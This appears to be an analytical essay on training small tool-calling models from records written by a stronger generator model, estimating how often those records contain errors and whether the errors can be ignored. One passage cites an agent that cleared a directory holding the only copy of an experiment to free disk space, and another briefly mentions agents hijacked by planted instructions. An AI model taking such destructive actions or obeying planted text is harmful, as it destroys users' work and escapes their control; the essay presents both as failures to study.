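# Can rare errors in training data written by a frontier model be ignored? The case of tool-call fine-tuning

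## How a strong model writes tool-call training data, and the case for ignoring its mistakes

A language model on its own produces only text. To read a battery level, send a message or look up an order, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to run a named function with given arguments. Large commercial models make these calls well but are expensive to run, so developers often train a much smaller model to make them. They have a strong model, the generator, write thousands of example records, then train the small model, the student, to imitate them.

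Fine-tuning also trains the student model to imitate the generator's mistakes, such as calling the wrong function. Developers commonly treat these mistakes as too rare to matter. They seldom argue for this in print, though there is a reasonable argument for it.

### One record, taken apart

Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, describe a tool call as a function name plus a dictionary of arguments, which an outside program reads and carries out. The model never runs the function itself. It finds out which functions exist from schemas, short machine-readable entries that give each function's name, purpose and permitted arguments. Here are two, slightly condensed, from a drone example that OpenAI publishes in its cookbook, a collection of worked code for developers:

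- `set_drone_lighting` controls the drone's lights for visibility and signalling. It requires one argument, `mode`, which can be `on`, `off`, `blink` or `sos`.
- `configure_led_display` sets the pattern and colour of the drone's LED display. It requires a `pattern` (`solid`, `blink`, `pulse` or `rainbow`) and accepts a `color` (`red`, `blue`, `green`, `yellow` or `white`).

When a user asks, "Can you make the lights flash in red?", the call in OpenAI's data is `configure_led_display`, with `pattern` set to `blink` and `color` set to `red`. OpenAI's records end with the call. In longer records, the drone's software then runs the function and returns a result, such as a status of `ok`, and the model tells the user that the display is now blinking red.

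Even a record this small could contain an error. Calling `set_drone_lighting` would make some lights blink, but it can't make them red. Passing `pulse` instead of `blink` would satisfy the schema but wouldn't give the user what they asked for.

Many tasks take several calls, and the full record of one task is called a trajectory. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as the standing instructions to the model followed by a series of turns. Each turn contains a user's request, the model's reply or tool call, and the tool's output. In the drone record, these are the question about the lights, the call and the status message.

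### From a list of tools to a trained student

Writing tool-call data starts with a set of tools. A company with a product already has them, while researchers who want broader data collect them or make them up. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, started from 2,000 public "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Xu and colleagues had a model invent tools to fit procedures described in ordinary web text. About 14% of the roughly 250,000 passages they sampled contained a usable procedure.

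Next, the generator writes requests. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee gave a strong model the schemas of fifteen phone functions and one worked example. The model wrote about 300 requests for each function and about 5,000 that need more than one function, such as checking the battery and taking a screenshot. It wrote the calls in the same step.

Pipelines differ most in how the generator solves the requests. Tan and colleagues let four generators work in a live environment, with real files and real tool output. Xu and colleagues had one generator, GLM-4.6, write the entire conversation in a single pass, including the user's questions, the tool calls and the tool results, without running any tools. The strongest generators are available to rent, and *ClawTrack* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

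The records are then filtered, some more strictly than others. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's program checks that each function exists, that the required arguments are present and that each value has the right type. Unlike the earlier APIGen pipeline, it doesn't run the calls. Xu and colleagues add a judge model, a language model that decides whether a record is acceptable and looks for argument values with no basis in the conversation. The *ClawTrack* filter is stricter. Of about 20,400 trajectories, about 7,200 had both a correct outcome and a good enough score for the intermediate steps, and the top 5,000 went into training.

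What remains is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which the student learns to reproduce the answers in the records. The student works through a trajectory one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token actually in the record becomes more probable. Tan and colleagues give the quantity that training minimises, which in slightly different notation is

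$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \left[-\log P_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right]$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position *i* in a trajectory of *N* tokens, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. The weight $m_i$ is 1 for tokens the generator wrote in the assistant's role (reasoning, calls and replies) and 0 for all others. The zero weights mask the request, the schemas and the tool results from the loss, so the student reads them but isn't trained to produce them. In the drone record, the labels are the call and the closing answer, which the student learns to produce.

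No term in that sum depends on whether the call was right. If the generator had written `pulse`, training would have raised the probability of `pulse` by the same rule.

Many developers don't update the whole student model, but the labels play the same part in training either way. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. QLoRA also stores the frozen parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA to train 0.63% of the parameters of one small model and 1.62% of another.

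### The generator's output as ground truth

OpenAI's drone notebook from June 2024 is unusually explicit about using a stronger model to write training data. It uses gpt-4o to create a "golden" set of prompts and calls for fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo. The notebook says that fine-tuning needs "correctly labeled data" and that the examples can be written by hand or generated.

A program first lists 57 possible calls, with gpt-4o filling in numbers such as altitudes, and a model then writes two requests to fit each call. The text says that gpt-4o does this step too, but the printed code names no model there and so uses its default, gpt-3.5-turbo, which is the student. gpt-4o also writes 17 requests for things the drone can't do, which are labelled with a function called `reject_request`. No person or program compares a request with its call. The only filter is nearly accidental. The code skips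 any reply it can't parse, which removed 14 of the 57 calls, including flying forward. The final file holds 103 records.

Several of them look wrong. One user wants the LED display to blink in yellow and gets `pulse`, while another asks for the same thing and gets `blink`. Three requests give a distance of 10 feet and get a `distance` of 10, though the schema uses metres. Someone whose laptop battery is running down gets the drone's battery saver, though the model's standing instructions are to reject requests it can't fulfil. The prompt for writing requests seems to come from an earlier example about cars, since it specifies the language of "a normal driver". This may explain why one request comes from a user who is too tired to drive.

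Training still succeeded by the notebook's own measure, with the student going from six correct choices to ten on ten difficult prompts. But `reject_request` was the right choice for all ten, so a student that had learned to reject everything would have scored the same. The notebook doesn't rerun its ten ordinary prompts after training to check for this.

A two-year-old tutorial proves little about current practice, but its vocabulary is still in use. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee call their generator's calls "gold". They name the lack of real users as a limitation, and trace some of the student's apparent failures to gold labels that were ambiguous about, for instance, whether a phone number should start with a plus sign. Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 187,542 examples from ToolBench,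 a public tool-use dataset. They describe the examples as high-quality, report no review of the labels, and list dependence on the training data as a limitation. *Close the Loop* (2025) goes further and presents the need for neither human annotation nor verification afterwards as an advantage of its pipeline.

Other papers state the assumption almost outright. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) says that methods that train on ready-made trajectories take the tokens "as the hard target". *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) calls it a natural hypothesis that stronger models write better training trajectories, then reports experiments that go against it. *ToolVision* (2026) departs from the assumption in practice. A committee of eight models scores every step that runs, and only trajectories with a correct final answer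 are kept, so an action does not become training material "merely because the teacher produced it".

The main reason to trust the generator is money. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) reports generating 17,880 question-and-answer pairs for about $14. It estimates that the same work by hand would cost more than $6,000, even at a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day. Tool calls probably take a person longer to write than these pairs, because the writer has to know the tools. Training is cheap too. Shemla and colleagues spent about $62 on computing time for their whole study. Even a modest programme of human review would therefore be the largest item in the budget.

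The other reason is that generated records are often the only ones available to train on. Companies rarely have logs of people using a tool they haven't released yet, and Xu and colleagues call good multi-turn tool-use records rare in the real world. *GenesisFunc* (2026) likewise gives the difficulty of obtaining and annotating real calls as its reason for using generated ones.

### The argument in five premises

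Spelled out, the case for training on the generator's records without measuring or correcting their errors runs as follows.

1. The generator is seldom wrong.
2. Its errors are scattered: they differ from one another and fall on unrelated requests.
3. A few scattered errors barely affect the student.
4. The records cover the requests that the student will meet in use.
5. Any harm that remains would show in tests.

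Therefore a developer can ignore the errors.

The case for ignoring the generator's mistakes is stronger than its critics may expect, partly because the generator's task is easy. A model that can carry out long programming jobs should have little trouble turning a clear request into a call with the schema in view, and pipelines often make the task even easier. Shemla and colleagues showed their generator the full catalogue of tools, about 2,200 tokens, then trained and tested the student without the catalogue. In OpenAI's procedure, a program fixes the call in advance and the model only has to phrase a request for it. A filter then removes the malformed records.

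A defender can also argue that the errors are scattered. A dataset may span dozens of functions and thousands of requests, and a mistyped phone number has nothing to do with a wrong screen brightness. If the errors were instead systematic, with the same wrong answer whenever a certain kind of request occurs, the defender can say that anyone who skims the file ought to notice.

The third premise has some mathematics behind it. Imagine that the records contain a great many requests equivalent to the one about flashing red lights, and treat each call as a single choice. Let *q(y)* be the share of those records whose label is the call *y*, and *p(y)* the probability that the student gives to *y*. The average loss on these records is

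$$-\sum_y q(y)\,\log p(y)$$

and it is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Say 97% of the labels are the correct call and the other 3% are spread over a dozen different mistakes. A student that fits the data perfectly gives the correct call a probability of 0.97. In use, developers often have the student output whatever it finds most probable, a setting called greedy decoding, which Rezagholizadeh and Samiee used. The student then makes the correct call every time, and is more accurate than the records it learned from. Nor does the conclusion need the errors to be very rare. With 30% of the labels wrong, the correct call would still win comfortably, provided that no single mistake came anywhere near it in frequency.

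Generated data covers rare functions better than logs of real use, where those functions barely appear. A developer can ask the model for 300 requests for each function, or have a program list every possible call, as OpenAI's notebook tries to do.

Developers also hold back part of the data and test the student on it before release. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee trained a student on data that had passed only structural checks, and its exact-match rate on 965 held-out records from the same source rose from 29.3% to 76.5%. A defender of ignoring the mistakes would say that this gain would have been impossible if bad labels had ruined the training.

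Money spent reviewing old records could buy new ones instead, and human annotators make mistakes too. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and generated data at equal cost, though for preference data (judgements of which of two answers is better) rather than tool calls. Generated data did better at small budgets, and human data caught up on helpfulness as spending grew. A team with a few hundred dollars is at the small end of that range.

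The first three premises together imply that the errors in the records do no damage, and the fourth is that nothing important is missing from the records. The fifth, about the tests, is a backup in case any of the others is false. A developer who trusted the tests completely would hardly need the other four.

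## What counts as an error in a tool-call record

Checking whether the generator is rarely wrong requires a definition of "wrong", and papers on tool calling define it differently. A workable definition of a label error is a label that a competent reviewer with full information would reject. Requests and tool results aren't labels, so a spelling mistake in a request or a garbled value in a tool result doesn't count.

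Full information means everything the generator could see when it wrote the label (the conversation so far, the schemas and any earlier results), plus any rules the developer has set for the product. It excludes anything learned later, so a sensible call to a server that turns out to be down is correct. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard to runs by AI agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, judging each step on what the agent knew then and "not in hindsight". *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a review of roughly this kind of 506 entries in a public dataset. GPT-5 read the full conversation, the available functions and the existing reference call, and flagged the calls it thought wrong. A reviewer then accepted or declined each proposed correction, or set the entry aside to edit by hand.

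### Ten kinds of error

*ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a correct dialogue in which someone books a bus from Vancouver to Seattle on the 12th, then spoils it in eight ways. Six of the ten examples below are taken or adapted from that paper. *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found the invented argument and the impossible request in generated data. The malformed call comes from *SWE-Lego* (2026), a project that trains programming agents. A student model made the needless call in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026).

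| Kind of error | Instance |
|---|---|
| Malformed call | An editing tool needs a range of line numbers, and the call passes a string. |
| Wrong tool | The user wants a bus, and the call is `FindFlights`. |
| Missing or invented argument | The user names no place, and the call looks up San Francisco. |
| Wrong value | The user is leaving on the 12th, and the call searches for the 21st. |
| Call where none was needed | The user asks about traffic laws in Texas, and the model calls `lawsuit_search`. |
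| No call where one was needed | The assistant confirms a booking without calling `BookBus`. |
| Wrong order | The call to `BookBus` comes before the search for departures. |
| Request that does not match its call | The user wants a new email address, but the tools can only list domains and fetch messages. |
| Invented tool result | The assistant quotes a departure time, though no search has run. |
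| Answer that the results do not support | The search returns a fare of $239, and the assistant tells the user $29. |

The $29 fare looks like an accident. It appears in the dialogue that Hamad and colleagues use to illustrate a call to the wrong tool, which means the dialogue has two errors. Even the dialogue they present as error-free includes a departure station that appears in none of the printed tool results, perhaps because they shortened the results.

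Errors often occur together like this, and papers count them differently. Hamad and colleagues record only the primary error in a turn. *ToolMATH* (2026) allows several labels for one failed run, while *Beyond State Machines* (2026) labels a run with both a wrong tool and a duplicate call as "wrong tool". Counts of a particular kind of error are therefore hard to compare across papers, and the share of records with any error is a safer figure to use.

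When a request doesn't match its call, the call may be correct and the request wrong. This is a particular risk when the call is written first, as in OpenAI's drone notebook. Either way, the student learns to make that call on reading that request, but the developer can choose to fix the call or the request. In *AsyncTool* (2026), for instance, human annotators corrected invalid calls and rewrote ambiguous task descriptions. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately plant such mismatches, along with wrong function names, to test whether AI models can clean them up.

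When the generator writes the tool results itself, as in Xu and colleagues' pipeline, the calls and answers that follow an implausible result can be label errors if they rely on something the real tool would never return. The implausible result itself isn't a label error.

### Hard cases

Some tasks have more than one correct record. A phone assistant that has to check the battery and take a screenshot can do either first. Neither order is a label error, and a student that has seen both can safely use either. However, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) found tool-calling tests that expect one path and can fail agents for reaching a valid result by another. In other tasks, the order matters. *Beyond State Machines*, which covers procedures for managing networks, counts calling the right tools in the wrong order as an error.

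A call is harder to judge when the request is ambiguous. Suppose the user hasn't said when they want to travel, and the generator searches for buses on the 15th. This is a label error even if the user did have the 15th in mind, because the generator had no way of knowing and could have asked. In the same call, Hamad and colleagues' assistant fills in one traveller, but few reviewers would object because the user had asked for "a seat". The generator may also have to guess which tool to use. *Disambiguation-Centric Finetuning Makes Enterprise Tool-Calling LLMs More Realistic and Less Risky* (Hathidara, Yu and Schreiber, 2025) describes company software in which near-duplicate tools fit the same request.

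Competent reviewers will disagree about some of these guesses. Iskander and colleagues applied a set of annotation guidelines to the same 20 records. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.67 on whether a request was specific enough and only 0.41 on whether the tools could meet it. Twenty records is a small sample, but the reviewers had written the guidelines themselves. A developer should therefore decide which values the generator may guess before anyone counts errors. If a request in a test set is ambiguous, it is better to treat the request as flawed than to mark the answer wrong.

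Whether a failed call followed by a good recovery counts as an error depends on how the developer trains. Suppose the generator passes a date in the wrong format, reads the error message and gets it right on the second try. If the tokens of the first call have a weight of 1 in the loss, that call is a label error. If the developer sets their weight to 0, the student still has the failed call and the error message in its context but learns to produce only the corrected call. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) uses this to teach a student to stop repeating itself. Its training data include trajectories with two needless repeats of a call, inserted on purpose. The repeats are masked, so they are not label errors.

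Discarding every trajectory with a failed call may even do harm. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) compares three sets of 1,200 trajectories for training small models to analyse remote-sensing data such as satellite images. The first set was hand-checked and free of errors, the second contained failed calls and recoveries, and the third was the second with the failed calls masked. A student with 4 billion parameters got 33.5% of 176 test tasks right after training on the error-free set, 37.5% after training on the second set and 41.5% after training on the masked set. Training on the error-free set also raised the share of the student's actions that triggered an error from 45.8% to 57.4%, while training on the masked set lowered it to 31.6%.

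The difference between masking and not masking is about seven tasks, and only three for a student model with 8 billion parameters. Including recoveries in the data may matter more than masking the failures. *SWE-Lego* does report a similar gain from masking, about two percentage points on programming tasks. It rightly leaves failures unmasked when they come from running tests or reproducing a bug, since a programmer who reproduces a bug wants to see the program fail.

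A run can also reach the right result by a wrong step. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The run counted as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion is still a label error when the run is used for training, because the student would learn to delete things in the same way.

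A correct record can also be marked wrong. In one test that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, an agent made all the expected calls and correctly gave the cost of the user's two remaining flights as $708. It failed because the answer key listed $1,628, which included flights the user had asked to cancel. They recommend scoring the tool calls, the task and the outcome separately.

Finally, a call can be right when the generator writes it and wrong later, after the tool's owner renames an argument. The generator made no mistake, so the call shouldn't count against its reliability. Whether the call is now bad for training depends on whether the record includes the old schema. If it does, the call still matches the schema, and the student learns to follow the schema it is given. If the developer leaves the schemas out, as Shemla and colleagues did, the student memorises an argument name that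 no longer works. Every record that uses the argument then has the same fault, so the errors are systematic.

### Wrong, poor and missing records

A correct record can still be poor, for example because the generator looks up the same timetable twice or writes a stilted reply. Iskander and colleagues count any needless call as an error. By their automatic measure, 45.1% of the training records in ToolBench, which an early ChatGPT model helped to write, contain such a call. A developer who doesn't mind an extra lookup would get a much lower error rate from the same records.

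It is sensible to count an extra call as an error only if it changes something. A second search for buses takes a little time, but a second `BookBus` buys another ticket. When scoring whole dialogues, Hamad and colleagues similarly allow extra lookups but no unnecessary actions. Rahman and colleagues are more lenient and never count a step that only reads information as an error. That is too lenient for training data, where a lookup in the wrong timetable is a label error because the student model learns to make the same lookup.

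An error rate doesn't count missing records. If a dataset contains no case in which the assistant should ask a question, the student won't learn to ask, even if every label is right.

### From calls to trajectories

A file's error rate depends on whether errors are counted per call, per request or per trajectory. *PluginEval* (2026), for example, scores whole requests, so a request with several calls fails if one argument in one call is wrong. The rate per request is then higher than the rate per call, and the rate per trajectory can be much higher still.

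If errors are independent, the conversion is simple. Let *e* be the probability that a call is wrong. A call is right with probability 1 − *e*, and all *n* calls in a trajectory are right with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The share of trajectories with at least one error is therefore

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per call | 1 call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 57 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
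| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 24.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 43.6% |

An error rate of 0.5% per call means one bad record in 200 for single-call records like those about the drone. For trajectories of 57 calls, the same rate means about a quarter contain an error. That length isn't unusual, as the programming trajectories in *SWE-Lego* averaged 62.5 turns. Conversely, if 5% of a generator's 57-call trajectories contain an error, only about 0.09% of its calls are wrong.

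*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this formula as only a baseline, because errors are rarely independent. In the programming runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 40.4% of the steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies reasoning steps rather than tool calls, reports a weaker effect, 8.9% against 3.1%.

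If the average rate per call stays the same, clustering means that fewer trajectories contain an error. At 0.5% per call, a hundred trajectories of 57 calls contain 28.5 wrong calls on average, however those are distributed. Let *k* be the average number of wrong calls in a trajectory that has any. The share of trajectories with an error is then exactly

$$\frac{n\,e}{k}$$

If no two errors fall in the same trajectory, *k* is 1 and the share is 28.5%. If each bad trajectory contains five errors, the share is 5.7%, and if every call in a bad trajectory is wrong, it is 0.5%. Independent errors would give 25%, which is close to the top of this range.

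The size of the drop depends on how long errors persist. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous call was wrong, and the average rate is still 0.5%. If 8.9% of the calls after an error are also wrong, 23% of 57-call trajectories contain an error. If 40.4% of those calls are wrong, the share of trajectories with an error falls to 16%. Errors also cluster when some tasks are harder than others. If 90% of tasks never produce an error and the other 10% have an error rate of 5% per call, the average is again 0.5%, but only 9.5% of trajectories contain an error.

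*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) has evidence that failures cluster in long chains of calls to online services. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the subtasks when they came one at a time. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35% of chains of 20 subtasks, but it completed 72.7%. Some of that gap is due to the grading, which skips some intermediate checks in a chain, so some successful runs contained errors.

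These calculations treat 0.5% as the average error rate over all calls. If it is instead the chance of an error when every earlier call was correct, the 25% holds however later errors cluster. Anyone who quotes a per-call error rate should say which they mean.

Whether or not errors cluster, the student learns from a file in which 0.5% of the calls are wrong. But clustering reduces the number of trajectories a developer would lose by discarding every one that contains an error. Even with a perfect detector, the developer would lose a quarter of the 57-call trajectories if errors were independent, but less than a tenth if they all came from the hardest tenth of the tasks.

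## How often strong models make errors in tool-call data

The first premise is that the generator is seldom wrong. Researchers who have checked samples of records for mistakes report error rates from 0.1% to 84%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they counted as an error and how long the records were.

### Two datasets from the early days of ChatGPT

Iskander and colleagues studied two datasets that ChatGPT helped write in 2023. ToolBench has about 125,000 training records that use real web services, with one to five calls each. ToolAlpaca has about 4,200 records with one or two calls each, and ChatGPT also wrote its tool documentation. gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, checked every record against six criteria, three for the request and three for the calls.

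| Criterion | A record fails if | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | the request leaves out details the tools need | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence | the parts of the request don't belong together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Solvability | the tools can't do what the user asks | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameter alignment | an argument is missing, wrong or invented | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency | the calls don't cover the whole request | 33.6% | 13.6% |
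| Minimality | there is a needless call | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| Any of the six | | 84.0% | 44.8% |

The bottom row overstates the share of label errors. A request that jumps between unrelated topics can still be paired with the right tool calls, and a needless lookup is often harmless. The arguments row is closer to what a developer should worry about.

The judge was unreliable at detecting argument errors. To test it, the researchers annotated 50 records from each dataset by hand, and the accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that about half of the records in each sample had an argument error. The judge caught most of those errors, but it also flagged about half of the ToolBench records whose arguments were fine. It flagged a much larger share of the samples than of the full datasets, so the samples may not be typical. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the hand annotation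 still suggests that argument errors are not rare.

Neither the hand checks nor a rule-based program found any invalid function or parameter names. The 2023 generator already wrote calls that looked right, and its errors were in the parameter values and in whether the call matched the request.

Iskander and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the data mattered. They trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on different selections from ToolBench and measured how many of 420 hand-cleaned test requests it then handled adequately:

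- 35% after training on 10,000 random records (95% interval 31% to 39%)
- 49% with 10,000 records that met the three request criteria (44% to 53%)
- 52% with 10,000 records that met all six criteria (47% to 56%)
- 45% with the original, unfiltered set of 73,000 (40% to 49%)

The filtered data clearly beat a random sample of the same size, and probably beat a set seven times as large. Most of the gain came from filtering the requests. That makes sense, because a vague or impossible request has no correct call, so removing it also removes a bad label. On ToolAlpaca, the student scored 54% with 2,000 filtered records, 48% with 2,000 random ones and 56% with the full set. With only 100 test requests, all of these differences could be due to chance.

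This experiment compares a file where most records fail some criterion with a file where few do, so it has little bearing on a file with one bad record in a hundred.

### Long trajectories from newer models

Current models are probably much more accurate per call than ChatGPT was in 2023, but developers now ask them for much longer records. In *VGR-Searcher*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter student to answer hard questions by searching the web and inspecting images. A stronger model, which they don't name, wrote the demonstrations. Its correct trajectories averaged between 35 and 57 tool calls, depending on the type of question.

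In a first collection, they let the generator work without any checks on its calls. They then ran a program over the 3,609 trajectories that ended in the right answer, and it flagged 40.1% of them for at least one of these faults:

- 23.7% referred to an image that didn't exist.
- 13.0% tried and failed to open a web address whose domain hadn't come up earlier in the trajectory.
- 8.9% contained a malformed call, such as one with invalid syntax, a missing argument or an empty search query.

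Malformed calls and references to missing images are label errors. The generator had the identifier of every available image, so any competent reviewer would reject a made-up one. A bad call is still an error if the generator later recovers, because Guo and colleagues train the student on all of the generator's calls, including those that fail.

The web addresses are harder to judge. Some were surely invented, which makes them label errors, but others may have been real sites that were offline or blocked the request. The program also missed any invented address that loaded.

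If bad web addresses are not counted, between 27.1% and 32.6% of the trajectories contained a clear label error. The lower figure is right if trajectories with a bad address had no other fault, and the higher is right if malformed calls and missing images never occurred in the same trajectory.

The rate per call is much lower. It follows from the earlier formula for clustered errors, with *s* for the share of trajectories that contain an error, *n* for the calls in each and *k* for the errors in a bad one:

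$$e = \frac{k\,s}{n}$$

With *s* at 27.1% and *n* at 57, about 0.5% of the calls would be wrong if each bad trajectory contained one error, and 1.4% if each contained three. The true rate is probably higher, because the program checked only for faults that take no judgement to spot. It didn't check whether a search query was sensible or whether the generator had reached the right answer by luck. A generator could get about 99 calls in 100 right and still make errors in more than a quarter of its trajectories.

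Guo and colleagues then had a program check each turn as the generator wrote it. If a turn failed, the generator tried again from the same context, up to three times, without being told what was wrong. The share of correct trajectories that were flagged fell to 9.8% (the appendix also gives 9.1%), and the generator answered about as many questions correctly as before.

Coding agents show a similar gap between calls and trajectories. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 public runs of SWE-agent, a framework in which a language model works on bugs in real software. They looked for calls based on false assumptions about the environment, such as opening a file that doesn't exist or importing `env` from a module that only contains `Env`. They used automatic rules to find candidates, then two researchers judged each one and a third settled disagreements.

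A developer would normally train on the runs that solved their task. There were 838 of these, and 835 of their 13,493 calls (6.2%) rested on a false assumption. If the errors had been independent, about 64% of runs with the average length of 16 calls would have contained at least one. Only 32.3% of the runs did, because the errors came in clusters of about three.

Some of the 835 calls wouldn't count as label errors, since an agent exploring unfamiliar code may reasonably guess a file name. However, the 835 exclude calls that ran without trouble but did the wrong thing. Only 14 of the 835 broke a tool's schema, or about one in a thousand of all calls. As with ToolBench, the calls were almost always well formed but were wrong far more often in other ways.

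Both of these studies looked at successful trajectories, so keeping only the successes does not ensure that every call is correct. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, kept only well-formed, successful trajectories from Toucan, a public collection of about 1.5 million tool-use conversations. They warn that individual calls in these trajectories may still be wrong, since the model may have corrected a bad call in a later turn. They nevertheless use the individual calls as the preferred answers in about 4.5 million training pairs.

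### Short records from newer pipelines

For shorter records, *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* compares ToolACE and APIGen, both from 2024, with a new dataset it introduces. Annotators read 100 random records from each dataset, with the dataset names removed. They used four of the criteria from the ToolBench audit: specificity, coherence, solvability and parameter alignment.

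| Dataset | Average share of criteria met | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ToolACE | 90.2% | 86.9% to 92.8% |
| The new dataset | 87.0% | 83.3% to 89.9% |
| APIGen | 79.7% | 75.5% to 83.4% |

The 87.0% figure is an average over four judgements per record, not the share of flawless records. It corresponds to 52 failures in 400 judgements. The number of bad records among the 100 could therefore be anywhere from 13, if each failed on all four criteria, to 52, if each failed on just one. The same calculation gives between 10 and 39 bad records for ToolACE, and between 21 and 81 for APIGen.

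The intervals are probably too narrow as well. They match a standard formula for 400 independent judgements, but each record received four judgements, which are probably not independent of each other. A record with a vague request, for example, is likely to fail on both specificity and parameter alignment.

The four criteria allow a rough comparison with the older data. Averaging the same rows of the earlier table gives a failure rate of 27% for ToolBench and 17% for ToolAlpaca, compared with 10%, 13% and 20% for the newer datasets. The older figures come from gpt-3.5-turbo and the newer ones from people, so small differences aren't meaningful. Failure rates may have fallen somewhat, but they are still far above 1%.

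*Close the Loop* describes a pipeline with no human annotators and counts its "hallucinations", mistakes such as calls to tools that don't exist and arguments that break the schema. The generator was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model for the job. The pipeline's own checks found 5,351 hallucinations in single-turn data and repaired 4,690 of them. In multi-turn data they found 3,399 and repaired only 410, and the developers had to discard many samples.

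The paper doesn't report how many records the generator attempted, so we can't calculate error rates from these counts alone. Another filter cut short 82 multi-turn conversations, which the paper puts at 1.2% of cases. If the hallucination count comes from the same set of conversations, the set contained about 6,800 conversations, with one hallucination for every two.

### Audits that found few errors

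Some datasets have very low error rates, though the two clearest examples from 2026 concern labels other than tool calls. *ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic agent trajectories, each labelled safe or unsafe. After automatic filtering, five of its developers read all 1,000 and reversed five labels, an error rate of 0.5%.

The unsafe trajectories also have finer labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that followed. Reviewers corrected at least one of these labels in 129 trajectories, about 26% of those that stayed in the unsafe group. The pipeline was therefore almost perfect when the label was coarse, but wrong about a quarter of the time when it had to specify more. A tool call seems closer to the finer labels, because it has to specify a function name and several exact arguments.

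*AgentDrift* (2026) covers agents that attackers hijack by planting instructions where the agent will read them. Each step in a trajectory has a label for its type. Reviewers read 1,200 trajectories in full and found that 99.6% had every step labeled correctly.

An earlier version of the data-generation instructions described the labels loosely, and fewer than one in ten of the attack labels were correct. The developers found this by inspecting the output, and they rewrote the instructions around explicit rules before accepting any data.

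### Why the rates differ

| Unit | What counted as an error | Data | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Breaks a tool's schema | Successful coding runs | Rules, then people | 0.1% |
| Call | Any false assumption about the environment | Successful coding runs | Rules, then people | 6.2% |
| One judgement on one criterion | Fails the criterion | ToolACE | People | 9.8% |
| One judgement on one criterion | Fails the criterion | APIGen | People | 20.3% |
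| Record of 1 or 2 calls | Missing, wrong or invented argument | ToolAlpaca | gpt-3.5-turbo | 33.1% |
| Record of 1 to 5 calls | Missing, wrong or invented argument | ToolBench | gpt-3.5-turbo | 47.9% |
| Trajectory of about 16 calls | Any false assumption about the environment | Successful coding runs | Rules, then people | 32.3% |
| Trajectory of about 35 to 57 calls | Malformed call | Search trajectories with right answers | Program | 8.9% |
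| Trajectory of about 35 to 57 calls | Any of three faults | Search trajectories with right answers | Program | 40.1% |
| Trajectory of about 35 to 57 calls | Any of three faults, after retries | Search trajectories with right answers | Program | 9.8% |
| Whole trajectory | Wrong verdict of safe or unsafe | Safety benchmark | People | 0.5% |
| Whole trajectory | Wrong category for any step | Hijacked agents | People | 0.4% |

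Longer tasks give the generator more chances to make mistakes, which accounts for much of the difference between the rows for calls and the rows for trajectories. This probably also helps explain why ToolBench did worse than ToolAlpaca. ChatGPT helped write both and the same model judged both, so the gap must come mostly from the tasks. Iskander and colleagues point to ToolBench's longer call sequences and the unclear documentation of real web services.

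The effect of a better generator is harder to isolate, because none of these studies gave an old and a new model the same tasks and the same reviewer. They also didn't test the case most favourable to the premise, in which a leading model of late 2026 turns a clear request into one call with access to the schema. The closest figure may be GPT-5.5's 94.9% success rate on single subtasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, or about one failure in twenty. Newer models may well do better, and a clear request to a well-documented tool is easier than most of those subtasks. The premise could be true for short records of that kind, but a developer would have to measure the error rate to find out. The search and coding data are strong evidence against the premise for unchecked trajectories of dozens of calls.

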